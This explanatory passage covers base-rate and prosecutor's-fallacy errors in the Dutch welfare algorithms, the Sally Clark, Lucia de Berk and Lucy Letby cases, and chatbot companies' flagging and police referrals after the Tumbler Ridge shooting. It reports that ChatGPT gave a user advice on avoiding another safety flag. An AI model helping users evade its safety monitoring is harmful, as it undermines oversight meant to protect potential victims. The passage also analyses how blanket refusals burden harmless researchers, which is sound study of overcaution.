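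The compensation scheme has also had trouble distinguishing victims from other parents. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The estimate comes from seven people closely involved in the assessments. If it is right, these payments cost at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back. Some overpayment may be reasonable if it spares real victims from having to prove their innocence again, but NRC also found that the mistaken awards had delayed help for those victims.

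### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021 Amsterdam began trying to build a fairer model for detecting welfare fraud. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of data to select applications for social assistance for investigation. An employee then examined the selected applications, according to the government's algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl. The city tested the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, and revised it when the tests showed a problem.

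From April to August 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications, hoping to find more unlawful claims with fewer false positives and less bias. Its evaluation, summarised on openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city abandoned the model. It also reports that city officials had found the system neither fair nor effective, which is less favourable than the summary of the evaluation. The two accounts conflict less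 on bias, since an inconclusive test does not rule bias out.

A model revised to treat groups equally in past data may not do so with new applicants, who can differ from earlier ones. The past data can also be misleading. Smart Check was trained on historical applications, so if investigators had scrutinized some groups more than others, Harcourt's ratchet effect could have affected the model.

Amsterdam avoided the worst feature of the childcare scandal, in which the parents in CAF 11 lost their allowance before officials had assessed their individual cases. When Smart Check wrongly flagged an application, an employee looked at it. The city also compared the model's results with its aims after five months and stopped using it. The tax authority kept nationality in its risk model for at least two and a half years, and removed it only when it no longer helped to predict errors.

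## Deaths in families and hospitals: when variation is mistaken for guilt

In the childcare scandal, Dutch officials assumed that hundreds of families all had the same high chance of being guilty. Experts in criminal trials have made a related mistake by assuming that every innocent person has the same small chance of bad luck. Some families are more likely than others to lose a baby, and some nurses are more likely to be on duty when a patient collapses. An expert who ignores these differences can make an unusual run of deaths look impossible to explain by chance.

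### Sally Clark and the 1 in 73 million

In November 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996 at 11 weeks, and Harry in January 1998 at eight weeks. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician and prosecution witness, estimated for the jury how likely a family like hers was to lose two babies to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death. Doctors use this term when a baby dies suddenly and a full investigation finds no cause.

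Meadow took his starting figure from a large British study that gave the risk of SIDS according to whether anyone in the household smoked, whether anyone earned a wage, and whether the mother was under 27 and already had a child. With all three risk factors, the risk was 1 in 214. With none, as in Clark's family, it was 1 in 8,543. Meadow multiplied 1 in 8,543 by itself and got about 1 in 73 million. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) records that he compared this to backing an 80 to 1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time.

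He also said that two such deaths would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. That is wrong even if squaring the risk is valid, because he applied the rate for the safest families to all 700,000 babies born each year. The average risk in the study was about 1 in 1,300. Squaring that gives 1 in 1.7 million, or one double death about every two and a half years.

### Why squaring the average fails

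Squaring the risk of one death to get the risk of two is correct only if the second baby's risk is the same whether or not the first baby died. But siblings share genes and a home, and the study had not measured everything that might matter. A first death makes it more likely that the family is at high risk, which raises the estimated risk for the next child.

Let r be the risk for each child in a particular family. If nothing else connects the deaths, that family's chance of losing two children is r². The chance for a whole population is the average of r² over all its families, and

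average of r² = (average of r)² + variance of r

The variance measures how much the families' risks differ. It is zero if the risks are all the same and positive otherwise, so squaring the average risk gives too small an answer whenever they differ.

Suppose that 1% of families have a risk of 1 in 100 for each child. The other 99% have a risk of about 1 in 58,000, which keeps the overall average at 1 in 8,543. In 100 million families with two children each, we would expect these numbers:

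| | High-risk families | Other families | All families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| First child dies | 10,000 | 1,705 | 11,705 |
| Both children die | 100 | fewer than 1 | 100 |

Among families that have lost their first child, 85% are high-risk, so a second child's risk of dying is about 1 in 117. Two deaths therefore occur in one family in a million, 73 times as often as Meadow claimed.

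Real families probably differ less than this. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (*Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings*, 2023) followed 2,384 siblings of Danish babies who had died of SIDS. Eight of them also died of it, about four times the expected number (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.5). A fourfold risk would change Meadow's figure to about 1 in 18 million. That correction may be too large for Clark's family, because the study could not adjust for smoking, and the 1 in 8,543 already applied only to households without smokers.

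British estimates are higher but less reliable. The mathematician Ray Hill first put the increase at 10 to 22 times, according to Plus magazine, and later at 5 to 10 times, according to a document from Australia's Folbigg Inquiry. Medical Xpress (2020) reports nearly four sudden deaths per 1,000 births in families that had already had one, more than ten times the national rate. But the figure for these families includes some deaths that doctors later explained, while the national rate counts only unexplained deaths.

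The philosopher Neven Sesardic defended Meadow in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). He quotes several specialists who believed that SIDS did not run in families, and points out that parents who have lost one baby may take such care of the next that its risk falls. He also argues that any increase in risk is unlikely to be more than fourfold. The Danish study later found clear evidence of an increase, with a best estimate close to his limit. Sesardic was therefore wrong to think the deaths might well be independent, but right that correcting for dependence would still leave a very small probability of two SIDS deaths in one family.

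### The chance of two murders

How a jury interprets the number matters much more than how small it is. Even if the chance that a family like Clark's would lose two babies to SIDS really were 1 in 73 million, that would not be the chance that she was innocent. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy, as in the example of the Archbishop's straight flush.

*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, calls this a far more important problem than the squaring. It applies the same reasoning to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, officials classified 14 as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a chance of about 1 in 2.2 billion that a family will have two babies murdered. Anyone who rules out two cot deaths as too rare would therefore have to rule out two murders as well.

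Both babies had died, and either explanation was very rare, so the jury needed to know which was less rare. Dawid illustrated this comparison with invented figures. If two cot deaths happen in one family in 5 million and two murders in one in 15 million, then 150 million families will include 30 with two cot deaths and ten with two murders. Before considering any other evidence, there is a 75% chance that a family with two dead babies has suffered two cot deaths. If the medical findings are five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds become 50 to 30 in favour of murder, and its probability rises from 25% to 62.5%.

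Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* reports that a British follow-up of bereaved families identified 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two families with probable double homicides. Given those odds of nine to one in favour of SIDS, murder would be 95% probable only if the other evidence were 171 times as likely after murder as after SIDS.

Sesardic argues that such comparisons make murder look too rare. He found that another of Dawid's estimates counted only seven infant murders in 1997, when police recorded 33. He also argues that some killings are probably recorded as SIDS. If a tenth of supposed SIDS deaths are killings, SIDS is only about 5.6 times as common as infant homicide. A parent who has killed one baby without anyone noticing is also much more likely than other parents to kill another. On Sesardic's figures, if more than about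 1.5% of such parents killed their next baby, double murders would be more common than double SIDS deaths, even if a second SIDS death in a family were four times as likely as a first.

That is quite possible. The count of 18 families to two suggests otherwise, but it is reliable only if the researchers recognised nearly all the killings. The comparison depends so much on undetected killings that it could never have shown whether Clark was guilty, which had to be decided on the medical evidence.

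### Why the court freed her

Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but thought the rest of the case against her was overwhelming. They did not know that the pathologist, Alan Williams, had received laboratory results showing the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine. Williams had told neither the defence nor the prosecution's lawyers.

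At the second appeal, in January 2003, another pathologist testified that infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions mainly because the jury had never heard this evidence. It added that the statistics alone would probably have been reason enough if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

Meadow's figure also had a reference-class problem, because it was the chance of something that few of the experts at the trial thought had happened. According to the judgment, the doctors largely agreed that Harry's death was not a true case of SIDS, and several gave the cause as "unascertained".

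### Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch nurse who worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital and on two wards of the Red Cross Hospital. After a child died suddenly in her care, hospital officials searched her past shifts for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations. A court in The Hague sentenced her to life imprisonment in March 2003. The following year, an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

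Henk Elffers, who wrote a statistical report at the prosecutor's request, used these figures:

| | Children's hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents on de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift on a ward had the same chance of an incident, whatever the time of day and whoever was working, and that incidents were independent of one another. Under those assumptions, a nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would be present for about three of the 27 incidents on average, but de Berk was present for 14. For each of the three wards, Elffers calculated the chance that a nurse would be present for at least as many incidents as de Berk was. He multiplied the result for the children's hospital by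 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because suspicion had begun there. He then multiplied the three results and got 1 in 342 million.

The last step, multiplying the probabilities, was a mistake even if his assumptions were true. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* that it makes anyone who works on enough wards look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary record, which half of all nurses would match on each ward, would get a figure of about one in a million after 20 wards.

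### If nurses differ

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, dropped the assumption that all nurses are alike. They gave several innocent reasons why one nurse might encounter more incidents than another. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, and a cautious nurse calls sooner. Nursing staff told them that terminally ill patients tend to die during the shifts of nurses they feel comfortable with. Nurses also work different mixes of day, night and weekend shifts, and the more qualified ones may look after sicker patients.

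In their model, each nurse has her own rate of incidents. The number she meets follows a Poisson distribution around that rate, and the rates vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution, in which many nurses have low rates and a few have very high ones. If m is the average number of incidents for someone with de Berk's shifts, then

chance of meeting k or more incidents = (m ÷ (1 + m))ᵏ

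Here m is 201 × 27 ÷ 1,734, or 3.13, and k is 14. The answer is 0.021, or one in 49.

Several changes separate this from Elffers' figure, and it is possible to see what each one does:

| Method | Chance of a record like de Berk's |
|---|---|
| Elffers' method, multiplying the wards | 1 in 342 million |
| Elffers' assumptions, combining the wards | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Poisson model, all nurses alike | 1 in 183,000 |
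| Poisson model, nurses differ half as much as Gill and colleagues assumed | 1 in 720 |
| Poisson model, nurses differ as Gill and colleagues assumed | 1 in 49 |

The reason is the same as in Clark's case. If all nurses have the same rate, the variance of the number of incidents is 3.13. Differences between nurses add the variance of their rates, which is 3.13² in this model, for a total of about 12.9. Fourteen incidents are then three standard deviations above the average instead of six.

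This is a large amount of variation, though Gill and colleagues call it "modest". In their model, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the rate of the other, and an 18% chance that one has at least ten times the rate of the other. Nobody knows whether the nurses differed this much. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) notes that the individual figures for the other 26 nurses at the children's hospital were unavailable. The one in 49 is therefore only an illustration. But even with half as much variation, several nurses in a few thousand would have a record like de Berk's without harming anybody.

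Meester and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They kept the assumption that nurses are alike but left out the children's hospital, because its figures had prompted the suspicion and so could not fairly test it. After correcting de Berk's number of shifts on ward 41 from one to three, they found a chance of about one in 45 for the Red Cross wards. This is weak evidence that incidents were more common on her shifts, and it does not show why.

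### Incidents that became suspicious because she was there

The figures were also unreliable. According to Gill and colleagues, investigators had no formal definition of an incident, relied partly on the memories of people who knew who the suspect was, and discarded incidents that happened outside de Berk's shifts. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts said they classed certain incidents as suspicious because she had been present.

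Missing even a few incidents would have greatly changed the calculated chance. At the children's hospital, all eight recorded incidents happened on her shifts, which on Elffers' assumptions has a chance of one in 9 million. If investigators had overlooked four incidents on other nurses' shifts, the chance would be one in 30,000, and if they had overlooked eight, it would be one in 1,900.

Biased classification can make a nurse look guilty even when no more collapses happen on her shifts than expected. Suppose that a nurse works a fifth of the shifts on a ward and that ten of its 50 collapses happen on her shifts, exactly as expected. Doctors who have heard rumours about her class eight of those ten as suspicious, but only four of the other 40. She was therefore present at eight of the 12 suspicious collapses. A statistician who took the classifications at face value would put the probability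 of her being present at eight or more by chance at about one in 1,700.

### How the statistics stayed in the verdict

The first court summarised Elffers' result as the probability that a nurse "coincidentally" experienced so many incidents. Meester and colleagues say this wording leaves it unclear whether the court had committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which Elffers had avoided. They say the appeal court certainly committed it when it questioned two of them as defence witnesses.

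The appeal court said that its verdict did not rely on statistics, but it still used the reasoning behind the number it had dropped. According to Gill and colleagues, the court required convincing proof of only one or two murders and treated the others as proved because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable.

The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to estimate the probability of guilt directly. According to Meester and colleagues, he started with a one in 100,000 chance that a nurse was a killer. He multiplied the odds by 7,000 for the incidents, by 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, and by five for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion". He then halved them because de Berk had never confessed. This gave a probability of guilt of about 90%, which is too low for a conviction. De Vos had allowed for some variation between nurses, but had to guess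 how much. If one in 49 innocent nurses would experience so many incidents, the incidents can multiply the odds by at most 49, and the same calculation gives a probability of guilt of at most 6%. Meester and colleagues thought that de Vos's numbers could hardly be justified, and the lower figure is no more reliable.

De Berk left prison in 2008, and a court acquitted her in 2010. As in Clark's case, new medical evidence was decisive. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*, the key development was the discrediting of the toxicological argument about the death that had started the investigation.

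### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

In 2022 the Royal Statistical Society published guidance on such cases. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, explain that they are harder than most murder trials because it is often uncertain whether anyone committed a murder at all. (Richard Gill also worked on the reanalysis of de Berk's case.)

The guidance puts the odds that any particular practitioner is a serial killer, before any other evidence, at around one in millions. If the odds are one in 5 million, and a cluster of deaths is a million times as likely if a nurse is a killer as if she is innocent, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a nurse with such a cluster is a killer is only about 17%. There are millions of nurses and doctors in the world, so some will have highly unusual runs of deaths by chance, and investigators look for those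 runs.

A suspicious pattern of deaths can have explanations other than coincidence or murder. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion after a cluster of baby deaths that may have been caused by new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles. On an English neonatal ward, a statistician worked out when deaths had begun to rise, and a doctor recognised the date as when the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. On one hospital's wards, deaths were most common in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so for most full-time nurses there, more deaths happened while they were at work than while they were away.

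Green and colleagues still see some use for statistics. Other doctors became suspicious of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, because so many of his patients died. Police then found altered wills and falsified medical records, and a jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000. By contrast, an American judge acquitted the nurse Jane Bolding in 1988, although an expert had testified that chance would produce so many cardiac arrests only once in 100 trillion times. The judge found that the prosecution had shown only that she was at the scene. An unusual death rate is a good reason to look for non-statistical evidence, and if a thorough search finds none, that counts in the suspect's favour.

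The guidance recommends that investigators consult qualified statisticians and a panel independent of both the suspect and the hospital. They should also consider every plausible cause before blaming a person. Experts who judge whether a death is suspicious should not know irrelevant facts, such as who was on duty.

This last recommendation seems to conflict with the judgment in Clark's case, where the judges said that a pathologist should learn the circumstances of a death, including any explanation a suspect has given, before starting a post-mortem. They worried that the examination would destroy evidence for or against explanations the pathologist had not yet heard. Both aims can be met if someone else decides what the pathologist needs to know. For example, a pathologist can be told that a baby may have had an infection without being told which nurse was on the ward.

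### Lucy Letby

Juries in 2023 and 2024 convicted Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse, of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. She is serving 15 whole-life terms. Her case has prompted the most prominent recent dispute about clusters of deaths in hospitals, but it differs from de Berk's because the prosecution gave the jury no figure for the chance of coincidence.

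The prosecution relied heavily on medical evidence. Its experts said that someone had injected babies with air, overfed them with milk or poisoned them with insulin. Blood tests on some of the babies showed high levels of insulin but little of a substance that the body produces along with its own insulin. The experts took this as a sign that the insulin came from outside the body. Police also found notes at Letby's home, one with the words "I am evil I did this". Letby denied harming any baby, and elsewhere in the notes she had written that she had done nothing wrong.

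The jury also saw a chart of suspicious incidents, all of which occurred while Letby was on duty. Critics object that it left out other deaths and collapses, and that investigators may have chosen the incidents partly because she was there. If so, the chart has the same defect as the list of incidents in de Berk's case. A fairer chart would weaken the prosecution's case but could not explain the insulin results, which is why much of the critics' argument is medical. In February 2025 an international panel led by the neonatologist Shoo Lee said it had found no evidence of murder and attributed the babies' deaths and deterioration to natural causes or poor care. The Irish Times opinion article *What if Lucy Letby never killed a baby?* (2026) questions whether there was any crime.

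In 2023, the RSS wrote to the public inquiry into the deaths, warning that it is hard to draw conclusions from suspicious clusters in hospitals. It later corrected a statement that had wrongly said the inquiry would look at the use of statistics in trials. In its report, published in September 2026, the inquiry found a "complete failure" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry examined the hospital's response and was not a retrial.

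The convictions still stood in early December 2026, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the Court of Appeal, was reviewing them. In July the Commission directed the Metropolitan Police to make enquiries about one aspect of the original investigation, and the force opened a formal investigation in August. Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November, citing alleged disclosure failures and reported concerns about the clinical safety of another prosecution expert, Peter Hindmarsh.

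## Chatbot companies and the police: judging intent from messages

In the hospital cases, investigators started with deaths and looked for a suspect. A chatbot company starts with messages about violence and has to judge which of their writers, if any, will hurt someone. Almost none of them will, but one ChatGPT user in Canada did in February 2026.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and died by suicide. Another 27 people were injured, according to The Next Web (2026).

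Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released her name. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

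Other parts of the story are allegations. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) summarises the province's allegations that safety staff recommended contacting the police, that Altman and other leaders overruled them, and that a warning could have prevented the attack. Press reports agree that some staff wanted to contact the police, but the allegation that Altman was involved in overruling them relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Survivors and others have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims.

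Most public information about the messages comes from Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who read large parts of both accounts. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that Follman found long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious. According to Follman, ChatGPT sometimes refused requests, but it also gave advice on how to avoid another flag. OpenAI has not told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The company also refused to give the chat history to the provincial government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

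### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company handles such cases. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and flag possible violations. Trained staff review the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, where investigators rate the risk using set criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

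These steps were not all new. An earlier Gizmodo article describes the same basic sequence of flag, human review and possible referral. After the shooting, OpenAI mainly changed the standard for a referral. It now says its criteria are flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time in the chat. It has also said it would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it found the account today.

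In October OpenAI announced measures that do not involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or said how many chats and accounts these measures will affect.

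### A billion users and 100 attackers

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack (these numbers are invented). Its automated system flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 attackers and about a million people who are not planning an attack, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is about one in 11,000.

Suppose next that human reviewers forward 80% of the attackers' cases and 1% of the others to investigators, who then refer 75% of the attackers' cases they receive and 2% of the others.

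| | Attackers | Others | Chance that a person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged automatically | 90 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 72 | 10,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Referred to the police | 54 | 200 | 1 in 5 |

By the end, a referral is strong evidence, but most of the people the company refers are still innocent, and it has missed 46 of the 100 attackers. Reviewing the million flagged conversations at five minutes each would also keep about 50 people busy for a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

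Reviewers may also share the software's mistakes, as second checks in surveillance can, because a convincing fantasy may fool both.

The police can add other evidence, such as whether the person has access to guns or was violent in an earlier crisis. Suppose they find both for 32 of the 54 attackers and six of the 200 others. A referred person with both has an 84% chance of being an attacker, and anyone else referred has a 10% chance. The relevant group is no longer everyone who wrote alarming messages, but those who also have access to guns and a violent past. The company usually cannot tell who belongs to this smaller group, which is a good reason to involve the police before it is certain.

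A flag is also more likely to be correct for some users than for others. Suppose that 10 million of the billion users write violent fiction and receive 600,000 of the false flags. Their false-positive rate is then 6%, about 150 times the rate for everyone else. If ten of the 90 flagged attackers also write violent fiction, about one in 60,000 flags on fiction writers is correct, compared with one in 5,000 for other users. A reviewer who used the average of one in 11,000 for both groups would be making the error of treating them as one. But the groups are difficult to separate because an attacker can claim to be writing a novel.

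### What one attacker can tell us

Knowing that the Tumbler Ridge attacker was flagged in June 2025 does not tell us how many flagged people become attackers. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, on a law firm's website, stresses that OpenAI staff had reviewed the account eight months before the shooting. Reading the flag as a clear warning in hindsight repeats the inverted conditional, because it confuses the chance that an attacker was flagged with the chance that a flagged person will attack.

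Suppose OpenAI's staff saw 1,000 accounts as worrying as hers in a year. If five of those users later attacked someone, the risk was 0.5%. If 250 did, it was 25%. Her messages, the ban and the killings could have been the same in either case. Journalists and lawyers have investigated her account because of what she did, but nobody investigates the accounts of people who wrote similar things and attacked no one.

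Her account should not be compared with the typical flagged account either, because a dozen employees debated it and some of those who had read her messages thought the police should know. This puts her in a much smaller group, probably with a much higher risk, but OpenAI has not published the rate of violence in any such group.

Even if the probability of an attack was low, OpenAI could still have been wrong to stay silent, since a small chance of several deaths can justify a phone call. The requirement that a threat be imminent also did not suit someone who might attack months later. But the province cannot be sure that a warning would have worked. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no legal grounds to arrest her or take away a gun.

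### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, how many users they were drawn from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Without the outcomes, nobody can work out what share of the people referred were dangerous. It could be 5% or 95%. Judging how selective the reviewers were would also require the number of flags. Even both figures would leave out the attackers OpenAI missed. If the number of referrals rises next quarter, the cause could be more violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold.

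OpenAI claims that referrals disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One covers a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whose chats over two months allegedly included plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

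If the 54 days were consecutive, the man was in custody by 20 June, so his case was not one of the third-quarter referrals. It may still be a success, but OpenAI chose to highlight it. The lawyer's complaint is also serious, because a sentence about killing someone can mean something different when a user writes it in reply to "what happens next in the story?" than when they bring it up unprompted.

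According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of violence referrals. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it. Possessing the material is itself a crime, and software can recognise copies of known images. A violent message, by contrast, is usually legal, and its importance depends on what the writer intends to do.

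OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The most useful addition would be a follow-up of a random sample of referrals and a sample of cases that staff investigated but did not refer.

### Should companies have to tell the police?

People who want a legal duty to report often compare chatbot companies with therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who find that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim. The judges accepted that this would produce some unnecessary warnings, but considered them justified by the lives that other warnings might save.

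The comparison is somewhat persuasive. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so the company may be the only one to know about a threat. OpenAI already scans messages and has staff read some of them, so a duty to report would not be the first intrusion on users' privacy. A company that decides for itself when to call the police also has commercial reasons not to, since users may object to being reported.

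But a therapist knows who the patient is, can ask what a remark meant and may have months of history to go on. A message from a stranger is weaker evidence than a therapist's judgement, and violence is probably rarer among chatbot users than among patients who threaten it. These are stronger objections than the difference in scale. A therapist who wrongly judged one patient in 1,000 to be dangerous might make that mistake once in a career, while a company with a billion users would make it a million times, but all the world's therapists together also see a great many patients.

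Telling the police may not be enough, either. Poddar's psychologist did alert the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff.

A legal duty would probably increase false alarms, especially if the law punished companies for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent person. In the invented example, if a company worried about penalties skipped its investigation and reported everyone its reviewers escalated, the police would receive reports on 72 attackers instead of 54. They would also receive reports on about 10,000 innocent people instead of 200, or about 540 more innocent people for each additional attacker.

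Under the threshold rule that doctors use, this is worthwhile if stopping an attacker does over 540 times as much good as a false referral does harm. That may well be true if a false referral only leads an officer to check some records. The harm could be far greater if armed officers visit someone in a mental health crisis. The police would also have to find the 72 attackers among the 10,072 people referred, and their own records might help. If they found a history of guns and violence for 60% of the attackers and 3% of the others, they could narrow the group to about 343 people, including about 43 attackers. A law that sets a low threshold therefore makes more sense if a trained police unit checks the reports before officers visit anyone.

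The privacy objection applies even to a perfectly accurate system, because the company must still monitor conversations that users think are private. Some people with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them, and then neither a chatbot nor a reviewer could direct them to help. An Epoch Times opinion article about a Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 objects to companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue give companies a strong incentive to avoid any breach. Department of Justice Canada's review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights that the bill's measures may affect.

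According to the text of Bill C-34 published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company must also tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, if any, for notifying the police, and how many notifications it made. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics rather than to report incidents, although later regulations could add further measures.

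Interrupting a chat is a sensible response to weak evidence because a mistake does little harm. A novelist who sees a crisis line number can ignore it. The duty to disclose would also help outsiders judge whether a duty to report is a good idea, but they would need to know both how many notifications there were and what happened after them.

### Choosing an answer for everyone who might ask

A company also has to decide how its model should reply to a message that might come from an attacker, and it can do this without working out what the particular user intends. Anthropic takes this approach with its chatbot, Claude, in a 2026 constitution that describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Claude usually cannot check who is writing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be the best policy for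 all of them.

The threshold rule applies here too, with refusal as the treatment and the share of senders who would misuse the answer as the chance of disease. If ten in a million would misuse it, refusing is better only if the additional harm from each misuse is more than about 100,000 times the benefit to each harmless user. That ratio is much lower for a question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, since most people who ask want to avoid an accident and a poisoner could read the warning on the bottle. The ratio is higher than 100,000 for detailed help with making a virus more contagious, because one misuse could kill thousands of people or more. A model should refuse that request even if nearly everyone who makes it is a student or a scientist.

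Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the tasks could do little damage.

A model can use a pooled rate here without making the pooling error, as long as it cannot distinguish between the senders. A user who adds that they want to hurt a classmate no longer belongs to the original group, and the model should answer as it would to other people who say such things. A harmless explanation is less reliable evidence that a user is low-risk, because an attacker can easily invent one.

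A refusal also does much less harm to an innocent person than a police referral. The student who asks about viruses doesn't get an answer, but nobody accuses them of anything. A company can therefore refuse a request from thousands of people without having grounds to report any of them.

OpenAI's October changes include a rule of this kind. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that people can still ask how the attacks affected victims and how to recognise warning signs. The rule therefore hinders harmless users less, since many of them can still get what they need. But it covers details available elsewhere online, so it may prevent little extra harm. The case for it is stronger if a chatbot makes those details much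 easier to collect and apply than a search engine does.

The method depends on guesses about who is asking, and companies rarely publish evidence for those guesses. The mix of senders can also change in response to the policy. If determined attackers learn to rephrase a request while ordinary users give up, a refusal will mostly stop harmless people. Historians, journalists and people who study extremism will meet these refusals repeatedly, while most users hardly notice them.

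### Verifying who is asking

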